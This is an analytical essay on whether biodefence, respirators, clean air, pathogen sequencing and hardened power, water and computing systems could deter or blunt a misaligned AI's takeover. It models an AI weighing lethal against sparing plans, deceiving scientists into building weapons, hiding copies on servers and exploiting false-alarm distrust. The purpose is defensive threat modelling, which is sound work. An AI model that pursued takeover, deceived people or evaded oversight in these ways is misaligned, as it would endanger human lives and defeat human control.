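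| Situation | Value of lethal plan | Value of sparing plan | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 0.85 | 0.80 | Kills |
| Biodefence | 0.77 | 0.80 | Spares |
| Another lethal method has a 0.88 chance | 0.83 | 0.80 | Kills |
| Hardening cuts the sparing plan to 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.70 | Kills |
| The AI has no reluctance to kill | 0.82 | 0.80 | Kills |
| The AI can wait, which is worth 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.80 | Waits |

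If the AI has another lethal method that works almost as well, biodefence hardly affects whether it kills people. The AI loses two points by switching to that method but still prefers killing. A superintelligence might have many such methods.

Hardening infrastructure could make a takeover more deadly. Suppose the sparing plan relied on hacking power and communication networks to paralyse governments without hurting many people. Hardening those networks makes this plan less likely to work, so the AI switches to the lethal plan. The takeover also becomes slightly more likely to succeed, because the AI had accepted a 0.80 chance of success in order to avoid killing, and the lethal plan has a 0.82 chance. But if the lethal plan also depended on hacking, hardening could make it less likely to work too, and the AI might still choose to spare people.

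An AI with no reluctance to kill would choose the lethal plan even if it raised the chance of success by only two percentage points. To get it to spare people, biodefence would have to lower the lethal plan's chance of success below 0.80. Even a moderate reluctance to kill would be valuable, because the defences would not have to lower that chance as far.

When the AI can wait, it still kills if there are no defences, because killing scores 0.85 and the best alternative scores 0.84. Biodefence makes waiting the best option, but waiting doesn't commit the AI to sparing people. *Extinction Attacks* points out that an AI could make deals with people, pursue its goals in secret or take over gradually, and still attack later. The paper favours deals, because a gradual takeover would make a later attack steadily easier. Whether waiting is good for people depends on what they do with the time. They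 might discover that the AI is misaligned, or they might hand over more of the economy to it.

An AI like this one kills only if the lethal plan's lead over the best alternative is bigger than the AI's reluctance to kill. A defence saves lives by changing this choice only if it reduces that lead from above the AI's reluctance to below it. In the example, reducing the lethal plan's chance from 0.90 to 0.86 wouldn't have changed the AI's choice, because the plan would still be worth 0.81. If the AI already preferred to spare people, biodefence wouldn't affect its choice.

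People could not estimate an AI's chances of success to within a few percentage points, and the AI might not be able to either. They would have to treat biodefence as making killing less likely to be the AI's best plan, without knowing how close the decision is. Biodefence could still reduce deaths if the AI attacked anyway.

### Deterrence by denial

Military strategists call this kind of defence deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail rather than by threatening to punish the attacker. An article in the security publication War on the Rocks proposes it for biological weapons in general, because attackers have less reason to use them against a country that can prevent them from causing mass damage. The article argues that technologies introduced during the recent pandemic have made such prevention more achievable.

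Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that even measures for responding to a pandemic, such as protective masks, could make biological weapons less appealing to future AI systems. States have another reason to avoid such weapons, since a contagious disease might kill their own people. An AI can't catch a disease, so it would share this reason only if it needed people. Deterring an AI that didn't need people would therefore depend more on defenses that make the weapons less effective.

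Vitalik Buterin argues that defences could deter an AI from attacking even if they weren't good enough for people to win. He accepts that a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. But he thinks an AI that already held a powerful position would be strongly discouraged from attacking if the attack had a high chance of at least partly failing.

The example helps explain how the AI's position affects the defence needed to deter it. If waiting is worth 0.84 to the AI and its reluctance is worth 0.05, it will attack only if the attack has more than a 0.89 chance of success. A fairly modest defence could bring the chance below that. But an AI that expects its developers to delete it next month might value waiting at only 0.10. With the same reluctance, it would attack if the chance of success were above 0.15, so a defence would have to be nearly perfect to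 deter it.

Greenblatt thinks weaker AIs are more likely to kill many people, but these AIs would often be the hardest to deter because they would have the least to lose. Their attacks would probably be easier to stop, though. Defences against weak AIs would therefore have to save lives mainly by limiting the harm once an attack begins, while defences against stronger AIs might save more lives by deterring attacks.

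Kokotajlo doubts that partial failure would be bad enough for a powerful AI. He agrees that Buterin's defences might prevent a sudden and total victory, but he doesn't think they would stop the AI from winning a war. Even if France had a power grid and networks that a superintelligence couldn't hack, he wrote, France would still have to defeat a huge army of robots and drones built in the United States and China.

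Their disagreement is largely about what happens after an attack partly fails. Suppose an attack has a 50 percent chance of partly failing, which would lead to a war. If the AI would win that war 90 percent of the time, its overall chance of success is 95 percent, and it attacks. If it would win only half the time, its overall chance is 75 percent, and it prefers to wait. With the same values for waiting and reluctance as before, the AI attacks only if it has more than a 78 percent chance of winning the war. Kokotajlo seems right that an AI in control of the world's two largest economies would have a better chance than that. But a long war could also destroy data centres and factories that the AI wanted to keep, so it might avoid one even if it was sure to win.

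Buterin says the defences would work only if local authorities that the AI doesn't control are in charge of physical security, the AI can't hack and disable everyone's defences at once, and it doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. An AI that had captured most governments could violate all three conditions. Deterrence by denial is therefore most promising against an AI that has a lot to lose but doesn't yet control the people and machines that would have to stop it.

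Experts on biological weapons don't think denial is enough even against human attackers. *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, calls it a cornerstone of defence but insufficient by itself. One reason is that it can be hard to tell who carried out a biological attack. The institute also wants to disrupt adversaries' ability to develop such weapons. Snyder-Beattie says a further weakness of his own plan is that an AI might combine biological weapons with cyberattacks or drones. Masks would then weaken one part of the attack but wouldn't make the whole attack likely to fail.

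### Could defences give an AI more reason to kill?

People who survive an attack might fight back. Soares, writing about an AI that feared people would build a rival, asked, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" For a similar reason, if defences left a large population alive, healthy and able to resist, an AI that had taken power without killing anyone might later decide that it had to kill them.

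In the example, the AI spares people because the sparing plan is worth 0.80 and the lethal plan is worth 0.77. Suppose the defences also make it harder for the AI to stay in power over people who are still alive, so that the sparing plan is worth 0.76. The AI then goes back to killing, because biodefence has lowered the value of both plans but left the lethal plan worth slightly more.

This objection applies even to something as seemingly harmless as masks, because they are valuable partly for helping people resist. Snyder-Beattie points out that in an AI takeover many more people might have to leave home to work, some to defend against cyberattacks or shut down data centres. He would like people to be able to fight such a war without biological weapons "ruining everything".

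How much the objection matters depends on how strong the AI is. If Christiano is right that a very powerful AI could make itself safe from people with almost no effort, their masks and generators wouldn't threaten it. If the AI is weak enough that people could still defeat it, their ability to resist is worth having even though it gives the AI a reason to attack. The objection is strongest when people are capable enough to threaten the AI but not to defeat it, which could happen after a partial takeover.

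The risk that a defence backfires also depends on the kind of defence. Clean indoor air and vaccines keep people alive but don't do much to threaten an AI by themselves. Protected data centres and independent chip factories could let people build the rival superintelligence that Soares thinks an AI would fear, so the risk seems larger for hardened computing than for biodefence. The risk from biodefence doesn't seem large enough to make it a bad idea, since people without any would be easy to kill from the start.

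Deterrence may not last. An AI that spared people only because killing them was risky could use the power it gained to dismantle their defences. It might then no longer need to kill anyone to stay in control, but people's survival would depend on whether it cared enough to protect them from the harm its factories could cause.

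## How far biological defences could blunt an engineered pandemic

Biodefence can deter an AI, or save lives when deterrence fails, only if it works against a pathogen that an intelligent attacker designed. The fullest proposal for such defences is the "four pillars" plan that Snyder-Beattie outlined to 80,000 Hours. The first two pillars, protective equipment and buildings with clean air, would keep people alive and essential services running. The third, early detection, would let people know when to start using them, and the fourth, vaccines and drugs, would eventually end the emergency.

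Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1 to 3 percent within our lifetimes. His team thinks the plan could at least halve that risk, which would lower the chance of extinction by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. He says much of the plan so far works only in theory.

He accepts that attacking is far cheaper than defending. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine for its whole population, and he estimates that an attacker could spend a thousand to ten thousand times less. But he thinks people could protect most of a city if they were willing to pay for it. Pathogens can't break through walls or filters, and heat, ultraviolet light and many chemicals destroy them. An AI might design a virus that evades every existing vaccine, but a filter would still trap the particles carrying it.

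### Respirators

Snyder-Beattie wants governments or donors to stockpile elastomeric respirators, flexible reusable masks with replaceable filters. The silicone model he brought to the interview blocks about 99 percent of particles. It also filters what the wearer exhales, so if an infected person and a healthy person both wear one, the healthy person inhales about a ten-thousandth as much virus. He thinks that reduction would stop even measles, the most contagious virus known. One set of filters lasts six months, and current tests suggest the mask can be stored for 20 years.

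Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Snyder-Beattie, had paid about $50 for a mask like this. Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that mass production could bring the price down to $10, or 50 cents per year of storage. At that price, masks for everyone in Norway would cost about $50 million, and masks for 30 million American essential workers would cost $300 million. He estimates that covering everyone on Earth would cost up to $100 billion.

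He says Norway would then have "no more pandemics", but this goes too far, because the mask blocks 99 percent of particles only while someone is wearing it properly. If people take it off for a tenth of the time they are exposed, they inhale about 11 percent of what they would have inhaled without it, instead of 1 percent. Beards break the seal, condensation builds up inside, and healthcare workers dislike how hard it is to talk through the mask. Snyder-Beattie had never worn one for a full working week, though his team planned to try.

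Masks did not stop COVID-19. This may be partly because they were in short supply and partly because the disease, though it killed many people, was not deadly enough to make everyone careful. People would probably take more care if most of those infected were dying. But if a pandemic spread for months before anyone fell ill, they would have no reason to wear masks until someone detected it.

### Cleaner indoor air

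People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep, so they also need buildings where the air is safe. Snyder-Beattie thinks ordinary filtration is probably the best way to make it safe. About 60 percent of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a HEPA filter, which hospitals use to catch very fine particles. If the outside air were also dangerous, people could blow filtered air into a building so that air leaked out through the cracks instead of in.

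Laboratories already keep mice without immune systems alive with little more than plastic, air filters and careful handling. It isn't clear that millions of families could protect themselves in the same way with leaf blowers and home-made filters, and nobody was working full-time on that question when he gave the interview.

Ultraviolet lamps can kill microbes in the air. Far-ultraviolet light is especially promising because its wavelength is so short that it barely penetrates skin, so people could stay in the room while the lamps were on. Snyder-Beattie wants more studies and wider use of ultraviolet light, but he doesn't think lamps could be everywhere within two years.

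Snyder-Beattie is more hopeful about glycol vapours for emergencies. Theatres use them to make fog, but even at concentrations too low to see, they dry out microbes and damage their outer membranes. Experiments in the 1940s, some in military barracks, found that glycol reduced airborne pathogens by a factor of about 10,000. Snyder-Beattie calls this close to a best case, and expects a factor of about 30 in an ordinary building, where fresh air constantly replaces treated air. American industry already makes enough glycol to treat all of the country's industrial floor space and many homes. He considers glycol extremely safe but would like more research on long-term exposure.

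Removing 29 of every 30 airborne particles wouldn't necessarily prevent 29 of every 30 infections. If an infected person were coughing in a small room, a thirtieth of the usual dose could still be enough to infect someone.

### Early detection

Doctors usually discover a new disease because several people fall ill with symptoms that ordinary tests can't explain. This can work quickly, as when scientists sequenced the virus that causes COVID-19 within two weeks of the first cluster in Wuhan. But it works badly for diseases that cause no symptoms for a long time. HIV usually takes eight to ten years to cause serious symptoms, and it spread for decades before anyone discovered it.

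Metagenomic sequencing is meant to catch diseases like this. Researchers read all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or a nasal swab, and look for anything unusual instead of testing for known pathogens. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which his programme funds, was sampling more than 20 American sewage systems. The project had found that influenza C, which most laboratories don't test for, was about as common as influenza A in one city in Missouri.

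He expected that by the end of the year of the interview, the project would be able to detect a new pathogen before it had infected 1 percent of a population. He called this "not very good". One percent of Americans is more than three million people. To catch an outbreak at a tenth of that size, researchers have to sequence about ten times as much material. They also filter most bacteria out of their samples, so they could miss an engineered bacterium that resembled a common one.

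A warning also has to be believable. BioWatch, a US government programme that looks for biological attacks in city air, has often raised false alarms because of naturally occurring microbes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes how these false alarms undermined trust in the system and complicated rapid responses. An AI could exploit this distrust, since officials who have seen many false alarms may wait for more evidence before they close airports or hand out masks.

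### Vaccines and treatments

COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year to develop. Governments and vaccine developers now hope to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Snyder-Beattie supports this goal but thinks 100 days could still be far too slow. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about 80 percent of China's population in six weeks.

An attacker could also choose a pathogen that is hard to vaccinate against. After 40 years of work, researchers still have no HIV vaccine, partly because the virus infects the immune cells that a vaccine relies on. Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile accidentally created a virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Snyder-Beattie therefore doubts that people could prepare medicines for every threat in advance, and expects they would have to develop most of them after an attack.

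In a January 2026 interview with Wiblin, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange was more hopeful about some preparations. Several vaccines that each aim to protect against a whole family of viruses, such as all influenzas or all coronaviruses, had reached the middle or late stages of human trials. He wants to give them to soldiers and essential workers before any attack. The vaccines would help most if an attacker modified a virus from one of those families, and probably much less if it built something unfamiliar.

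Snyder-Beattie thinks medicine may favour defenders in the long run. Anything that copies itself has to take in materials and run delicate machinery, so there should be some molecule that jams it, an idea he calls the wrench hypothesis. A poison can jam human cells too, but poisons don't copy themselves and spread. The hypothesis is a reason to expect that treatments are possible in principle, but it gives no estimate of how long they would take to find. He doesn't expect rapid drug design within two and a half years, the deadline he has set for the rest of the plan.

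### Buterin's calculation

Vitalik Buterin argues that several moderate defences could together stop an airborne pandemic. He suggests that better air could reduce transmission fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they quarantine, could reduce it another threefold. Even a crude boost to the immune system in people's airways could reduce it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut transmission 18-fold, which he rounds to "perhaps 10-20x".

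A disease spreads when each infected person infects more than one other person on average. R0 is that average when nobody is immune, and R is the average once defences are in place. If R0 is 6, an 18-fold cut brings R down to 0.33, and the outbreak dies out.

Buterin says the defences would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles. Epidemiologists usually put the R0 of measles at 12 to 18. If nobody were immune, an 18-fold cut would be just enough for the top of that range, but a tenfold cut would leave even the bottom at 1.2, so his claim holds only near the upper end of his own estimate. He offers the three factors as illustrations and gives no measurements for them. His figure for air is smaller than the 30-fold reduction that Snyder-Beattie expects from glycol, though a drop in airborne particles isn't the same as a drop in infections.

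Multiplying the factors assumes that each defence works as well alongside the others as it does alone. An attacker could break this assumption by designing a pathogen that the tests miss. Without the threefold reduction from testing, the remaining defences would cut transmission sixfold, and an R0 of 6 would fall only to 1. Filters would still work if the attacker disabled the tests, as long as the filters had power.

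The biggest gap in the calculation is coverage. Suppose R0 is 6 and only half of all transmission would take place where the defences are in use. The defences cut that half 18-fold and leave the other half alone:

R = 6 × (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 18) ≈ 3.2

Even perfect defences in those places would only bring R down to 3. The table repeats this simplified calculation for other levels of coverage and for a disease about as contagious as measles. The calculation assumes that everyone mixes evenly and nobody changes their behaviour.

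| Share of transmission that the defences cover | R if R0 is 6 | R if R0 is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 15 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 7.9 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With an R0 of 6, the defences have to cover about 88 percent of transmission to stop the outbreak. Protecting only offices, schools and hospitals would not be enough, because a lot of transmission happens at home. A rich country might reach 88 percent within its own borders while the disease spread freely elsewhere.

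Partial coverage would still slow an outbreak. Suppose each round of infection takes five days and the outbreak begins with 80 people. With an R of 6, it would reach 80 million people, about 1 percent of humanity, in about 39 days. With an R of 3.2 it would take 60 days, and with an R of 1.8 about four months, which is longer than vaccine developers' 100-day target.

Under the same assumptions, an outbreak with an R of 6 could reach most of the population within about two weeks of being detected, if it was detected only after infecting 1 percent of people. Ten times as much sequencing would add only about six days of warning. Early detection would help far more against a disease that spread slowly or caused no symptoms for months.

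In *AI 2027*, the AI releases a dozen silent pathogens and triggers them only after they have infected almost everyone. Buterin argues that widespread sequencing would very likely catch such an attack, even if each pathogen was harmless on its own. That seems right if the sequencing is frequent, nobody has tampered with it, and people act on the warning before anyone falls ill.

### What exists in 2026

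Most of these defences are still proposals or small projects. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the US Department of Defense had ordered some elastomeric respirators, and that he knew of no other large order. The nonprofit he hoped would make and distribute them had only just started and had an interim chief executive. His programme had given out hundreds of millions of dollars, but most of its current budget went to prevention. He estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked full-time on the worst biological catastrophes.

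Government support is uneven. The US Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority funded research behind the respirator that Snyder-Beattie favours. The Trump administration proposed cutting the agency's budget by about a third for 2026, but Congress refused. The Federation of American Scientists reported in January 2026 that experts at its roundtable considered monitoring and incident response underdeveloped given the pace of technological change.

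The same experts thought one of the most practical defences was DNA screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. But screening compares orders with known threats, and Moulange told Wiblin that off-the-shelf AI tools could already redesign a known toxin so that standard screening missed it. He also said that people were "barely starting" to build the kind of defensive technology he recommends.

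Buterin points out that the AI in *AI 2027* covers forests and fields with factories and solar panels by 2030, and reasons that in such a world the second-strongest AI could install filters, lamps and sensors in every building. His argument therefore doesn't depend on the defences that exist now. Snyder-Beattie worries that a hostile AI could design many weapons before a friendly AI, even a smarter one, could manufacture enough masks and filters. Stockpiling masks in advance would remove much of that disadvantage.

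### What AI can already do in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on whether AI helps beginners. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants received no training in laboratory techniques and had to work out which materials they needed.

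Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of finishing. People with AI got further on average, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

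The trial ended in August 2025, and models have improved a lot since. Moulange also argues that AI helps people with some expertise more than it helps beginners, who may fail whatever advice they get, or the best experts, who don't need much help. He points to a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Expert virologists scored about 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, and the best AI models of early 2025 scored about 45 percent.

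The AI company Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose shortage makes new kinds of weapon hard to develop. In June 2026, Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the decision about CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

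Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, reaches the same decision about both thresholds "with some uncertainty". In a review of the public evidence, MCNAIR pointed out that Anthropic's decision about CB-2 depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such evaluations may be too slow for a company that releases a new model every few months.

### Why this says little about an AI acting for itself

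These studies are about what a person could do with an AI's help. An AI trying to take over would be in almost the opposite position, with plenty of expertise but unable to do laboratory work by hand. The beginners failed largely at that practical work, but an AI could pay skilled scientists to do it, deceive them about its purpose, or use automated laboratories. Many people in the Soviet weapons programme thought they were doing ordinary research on disease. Hong and colleagues deliberately cut their participants off from outside help, so the trial didn't measure how well an AI could recruit it.

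Anthropic's thresholds have a similar limitation. A model below CB-2 can't yet replace rare experts. This is some evidence that it couldn't design a new weapon alone, but we can infer very little from it about a superintelligence.

The difficulty of laboratory work gives people some protection against an AI. In his interview with Wiblin, Moulange argued that even a superintelligence would need DNA, equipment and people who could use it. Suppliers could refuse suspicious orders, and companies could restrict what AI systems do in laboratories without supervision. Wiblin thought that such measures might be futile if AI became vastly smarter than humanity within weeks, but that if it improved gradually, each extra obstacle would make an attack less attractive. This distinction seems fair, but an AI that improved gradually could also end up running most laboratories because people had invited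 it to.

### An attacker that tries again

Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that his plan assumes someone stops the attacker after the first attack. He thinks this assumption is reasonable for a terrorist group or a small state, because the rest of the world would turn against it. He is less confident about an AI, which could hide copies of itself on many servers.

Repeated attacks would weaken some defences much more than others. A vaccine against the first pathogen might do nothing against the second, so researchers might have to start again each time. An AI that released a new pathogen every two months would stay ahead of a 100-day vaccine programme. Masks and filters don't depend on which pathogen is in the air, so they would work about as well against the fifth as against the first, though filters would wear out and people would probably lose patience. Against an AI that adapts, money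 therefore seems better spent on filtration than on vaccines for particular diseases.

The AI could also adapt by choosing something that doesn't spread through the air from person to person. Contaminated water or disease-carrying insects would bypass many air filters, and protecting the lungs wouldn't make other routes into the body safe. Snyder-Beattie argues, however, that the lungs are by far the easiest route, since their surface area is about 10,000 times that of the eyes, and that people can improvise goggles much more easily than respirators.

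### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made them, and Moulange said estimates put them at least ten years away, though some leading biologists fear AI could shorten that time.

Immune systems recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria or break them down. The bacteria could then infect people, other animals and perhaps plants. However, they could digest fewer nutrients than ordinary bacteria and would adapt more slowly. Snyder-Beattie doesn't expect them to replace ordinary bacteria, but he fears that small amounts could persist almost everywhere. He thinks the chance of catastrophe if someone released them tomorrow would be more than 10 percent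 but probably no more than 80 percent.

Buterin's calculation doesn't apply to mirror bacteria, because people would catch them from soil, trees and dust as well as from one another, so getting R below 1 would not end the danger. Buterin himself says his biological argument doesn't cover mirror life, though he thinks mirror life couldn't give an AI a sudden, clean victory either.

Antibiotics might work, but people would have to take them every day for the rest of their lives. Snyder-Beattie estimates that all of America's antibiotic production, including what goes to farms, would cover only about 10 percent of Americans. He thinks there is a decent chance that masks that cut exposure a hundredfold would be enough to keep people alive outdoors. If not, people would need a supply of filtered air and would have to live in sealed buildings with fans that run constantly.

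Nearly all the scientists involved now agree that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Snyder-Beattie thinks this agreement has cut the risk by a factor of two to four, and he puts the remaining chance that the bacteria cause human extinction at perhaps 0.25 percent. But the agreement wouldn't bind a misaligned AI, and would hinder one only by leaving fewer of the necessary tools and materials available.

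### Losing the crops

Mirror bacteria or an engineered plant disease could also destroy harvests, and masks would not help with the food shortage. Snyder-Beattie asked a researcher to assume that every crop in the United States died at the worst point in the growing season and that none would ever grow again. The country has about 18 months of food in storage, and the researcher found that it could then feed everyone for about 500 years on bacteria that live on natural gas.

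This would take about 15 percent of America's natural gas production, 6 percent of its electricity and roughly $500 billion of new equipment. Companies already make fish food this way, so the technology exists. But nobody has tried to build it on that scale in 18 months, let alone while workers were sheltering from a pandemic. It would be impossible if an attacker also shut down the gas supply or the power grid, and most other countries would find it harder than the United States.

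### What buying time is worth

Snyder-Beattie's plan is meant to buy time for medicine, but people may not need the medicine if the disease spreads only from person to person. Once masks and clean air hold R, the average number of people each case infects, below 1, the outbreak shrinks, and a few months of protection could end it. People would still need medicine if too few of them were protected, if the pathogen persisted in the environment, or if the attacker kept releasing new pathogens.

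The time gained by biological defences is much less useful if the AI controls the laboratories that would make the cure. Snyder-Beattie imagines an AI that tells scientists they are developing treatments when they are really building the next generation of weapons. Even without sabotage, the AI could decide who got the medicine and what they had to do in return. To prevent this, countries would have to keep some laboratories, factories and supply chains out of its reach, which would be hard, since some COVID-19 vaccines needed more than 200 components from many countries.

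People could also use the time to stop the AI, for example by cutting off its money and electricity, and make the cure afterwards. Six months could be enough for this if the AI still depended on people and they knew it was responsible for the attack.

If the AI already runs the economy and commands the robots, a delay probably helps the AI more than it helps people. The AI can build more factories while people shelter behind filters that will eventually wear out.

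## What hardening power, water, food and computing systems could change

A household sheltering from a pandemic needs electricity to run its filter fans and deliveries of water, food and medicine. An AI could therefore undermine biological defences by attacking the power grid, and an attack on the grid alone could also kill people. Hardening can help people survive when these systems fail, and it can stop an AI from seizing the systems, but few measures do both well.

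### Surviving a failure and preventing a seizure

A year's supply of rice can keep a family alive no matter who runs the power grid, but it does not stop an AI from taking control of the grid. Verified control software, which engineers have mathematically proved to follow certain rules, makes a power station harder to hijack, but it does not keep people fed if drones bring down the transmission lines or the station's owner already takes instructions from the AI.

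Food stores make an AI takeover less deadly, but not much less likely. Secure software might make a takeover less likely, but it can also block a way for an AI to take power without killing anyone, so it carries more risk than food stores of pushing an AI towards killing.

Engineers can use a hand-operated switch at a substation to restore power after an attack, and nobody can operate it over the internet.

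### How a long power cut kills

A power cut kills some people within hours. Home ventilators run out of battery, and people die of heat, cold or fumes from badly placed generators. After that, most of the danger comes from other systems that need electricity:

- Water pumps stop, and taps run dry once the water towers are empty. Sewage pumps stop too, so people who drink from rivers and ponds are more likely to fall ill.
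- Filling stations can't pump fuel, so lorries stop delivering. Most supermarkets have only a few days' food.
- Hospitals can run on generators until their fuel runs out. Dialysis patients need machines and clean water, and insulin spoils faster without a fridge.

These failures make each other worse. Crews can't repair the grid without fuel and working phones, water treatment plants need chemical deliveries, and many power stations need water for cooling.

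Even short blackouts kill people. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that New York City's August 2003 blackout, which lasted about a day, caused about 90 extra deaths, raising deaths 28 percent above normal.

Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and some customers waited almost a year for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than normal had died by the end of the following February. That is about 0.09 percent of the 3.3 million residents and includes deaths from the storm itself. In a household survey, Kishore and colleagues (2018) attributed about a third of deaths after the hurricane to delayed or interrupted medical care.

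The best-known estimate for a whole country is far higher. In 2008 a congressman asked William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic attack, about a novel in which 90 percent of Americans die within a year of such an attack. Graham thought this was in the right range. He reasoned that without modern infrastructure the United States might support about 30 million people in a mostly rural economy, a tenth of its population at the time. This is a guess about how many people the land could feed, not a model of who would die or when. It assumes that infrastructure fails nationwide, that repairs and foreign help don't arrive in time, and that farm output falls to pre-industrial levels.

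Puerto Rico's death rate would mean about 7 million deaths among 8 billion people, and Graham's would mean about 7 billion. Much of the difference comes from outside help. Ships and aircraft brought Puerto Rico fuel, food and generators from a mainland whose infrastructure still worked. If an AI disabled grids everywhere, nobody could send such help, and the AI could attack the repair crews. Puerto Rico's figure is therefore a poor guide to a global attack, but Graham's is probably too high for any attack that leaves people able to repair part of the grid.

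### Feeding people without industry

ALLFED, a research organisation that Denkenberger co-founded, has studied how much food people could grow if industry stopped worldwide. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) modelled harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. In the first year, when farmers could ration existing stocks of fertiliser, pesticide and fuel, harvests fell by 15 to 37 percent. The loss grew to 35 to 48 percent once those stocks ran out, and to as much as 75 percent in some regions that rely heavily on industry.

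Those losses would be terrible, but well short of 90 percent. People directly eat only a little over half of the calories in the world's crops, because most of the rest goes to animals and biofuel. If harvests fell by 40 percent and people ate nearly everything that was left, there might be roughly enough food for everyone. Earlier ALLFED research suggested ways to grow or catch more food, such as planting more land, using wood ash as fertiliser and fitting fishing boats with sails.

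Moving the food may be harder than growing it. A city of 10 million people could starve while grain sat in silos a few hundred kilometres away. ALLFED also models a disaster that happens once, whereas an AI could burn the grain stores after people had adapted. Food stored close to where people live would give them time to reorganise transport, and many small stores would be harder to destroy than a few large ones.

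### Keeping water and power on locally

Water is even harder to deliver than food. The Sphere standards, which aid agencies use in emergencies, set a minimum of 15 litres per person per day. A city of a million people would need 15 million litres a day, or 500 loads in 30,000-litre tankers. Buying generators for the main pumps and storing a month's fuel would probably be much easier than finding enough tankers in an emergency.

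A power island is a small area that can disconnect from the grid and supply itself, for instance with solar panels and batteries. A town could use one to run its waterworks, clinic and phone masts during a wider blackout. Most home solar panels switch off when the grid fails unless the owner has installed extra equipment.

In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by operating switches remotely. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. Manual operation works only if the equipment has hand controls and the staff know how to use them, and a utility that automates to save money can gradually lose both. Manual operation also can't repair physical damage. A large transformer can take more than a year to replace, so utilities need spares.

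### Keeping an AI out of the controls

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. For a dam, one requirement might be that the gates never open when the river below is above a certain level. Engineers express the program and the requirement in mathematics, and another program checks every step of the proof. The proof covers every situation the program might encounter, while testing can try only some of them.

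A proof can still mislead if the specification leaves something out or the hardware doesn't behave as the engineers assumed. Proofs have also taken a lot of work. The seL4 kernel, a small core that controls the other software on a computer, has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and proving it correct took about 20 person-years. AI may be reducing that work. Ron Minsky, of the trading firm Jane Street, says that such methods weren't worth the effort until recently and that coding agents have made them easier to apply. This is weak evidence, because his remark comes from a sponsor's message in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) that also advertises jobs.

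Isolation means leaving an attacker no path into a system. A water company can keep its pump controls off the internet, or use a one-way link that sends readings out but lets no commands in. Isolation can fail when people bring in infected devices. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection, and it probably arrived on a USB stick.

Proofs and isolation don't help much if a chip contains a hidden circuit. Vitalik Buterin points to IRIS, a project that uses infrared light to look inside finished chips, as a starting point for better checks. He expects manufacturers would eventually have to make critical parts in a way that lets others verify each step.

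### Does computer security favour defenders in the long run?

Buterin thinks computer security will strongly favour defenders in the long run, though many people consider it hopeless and think the best anyone can do is fix flaws quickly. He accepts that if only the attacker has a superintelligent tool for finding flaws, it will find a lot of them. But once similar tools are widely available, developers can run them before releasing a program and fix the flaws an attacker would have found.

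He also cites a fall in the number of flaws per thousand lines of the most carefully written code. Those figures come from a survey by GPT Deep Research, an AI research tool, so they add little to his argument.

Buterin expects flaws to remain where human intentions are hard to pin down, and in unimportant software, where companies would rather add features than security. He thinks neither case applies to the systems that keep people alive. He says that if 100 million superintelligent AIs can't produce code without such flaws, superintelligence must be much less powerful than *AI 2027* assumes.

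An invented example shows why he wants the critical code to be small. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, its developer finds each with 99 percent probability, and an attacker finds each one the developer missed with 90 percent probability. The attacker then has about a 60 percent chance of finding at least one. If the critical part is small enough to start with only five flaws, that chance falls to about 4 percent.

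If 1,000 water companies each used different software with a 4 percent risk of being breached, the attacker could expect to break into about 40 of them. If they all used the same software, the attacker would usually break into none of them but occasionally into all of them. A country trying to avoid mass deaths should probably prefer that the companies use different software, because people in the unaffected cities could help the others.

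Buterin admits that he is more optimistic than most very smart people in cybersecurity. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* rates the field as moderately favourable to attackers, though it calls its ratings speculative. According to the paper, it is unclear whether verification can scale to large systems and how quickly defenders would adopt it. The paper also argues that a defensive AI has to obey the law, so a security company may be able to do little outside its client's servers, while a hostile AI can spread to any computer it can hack.

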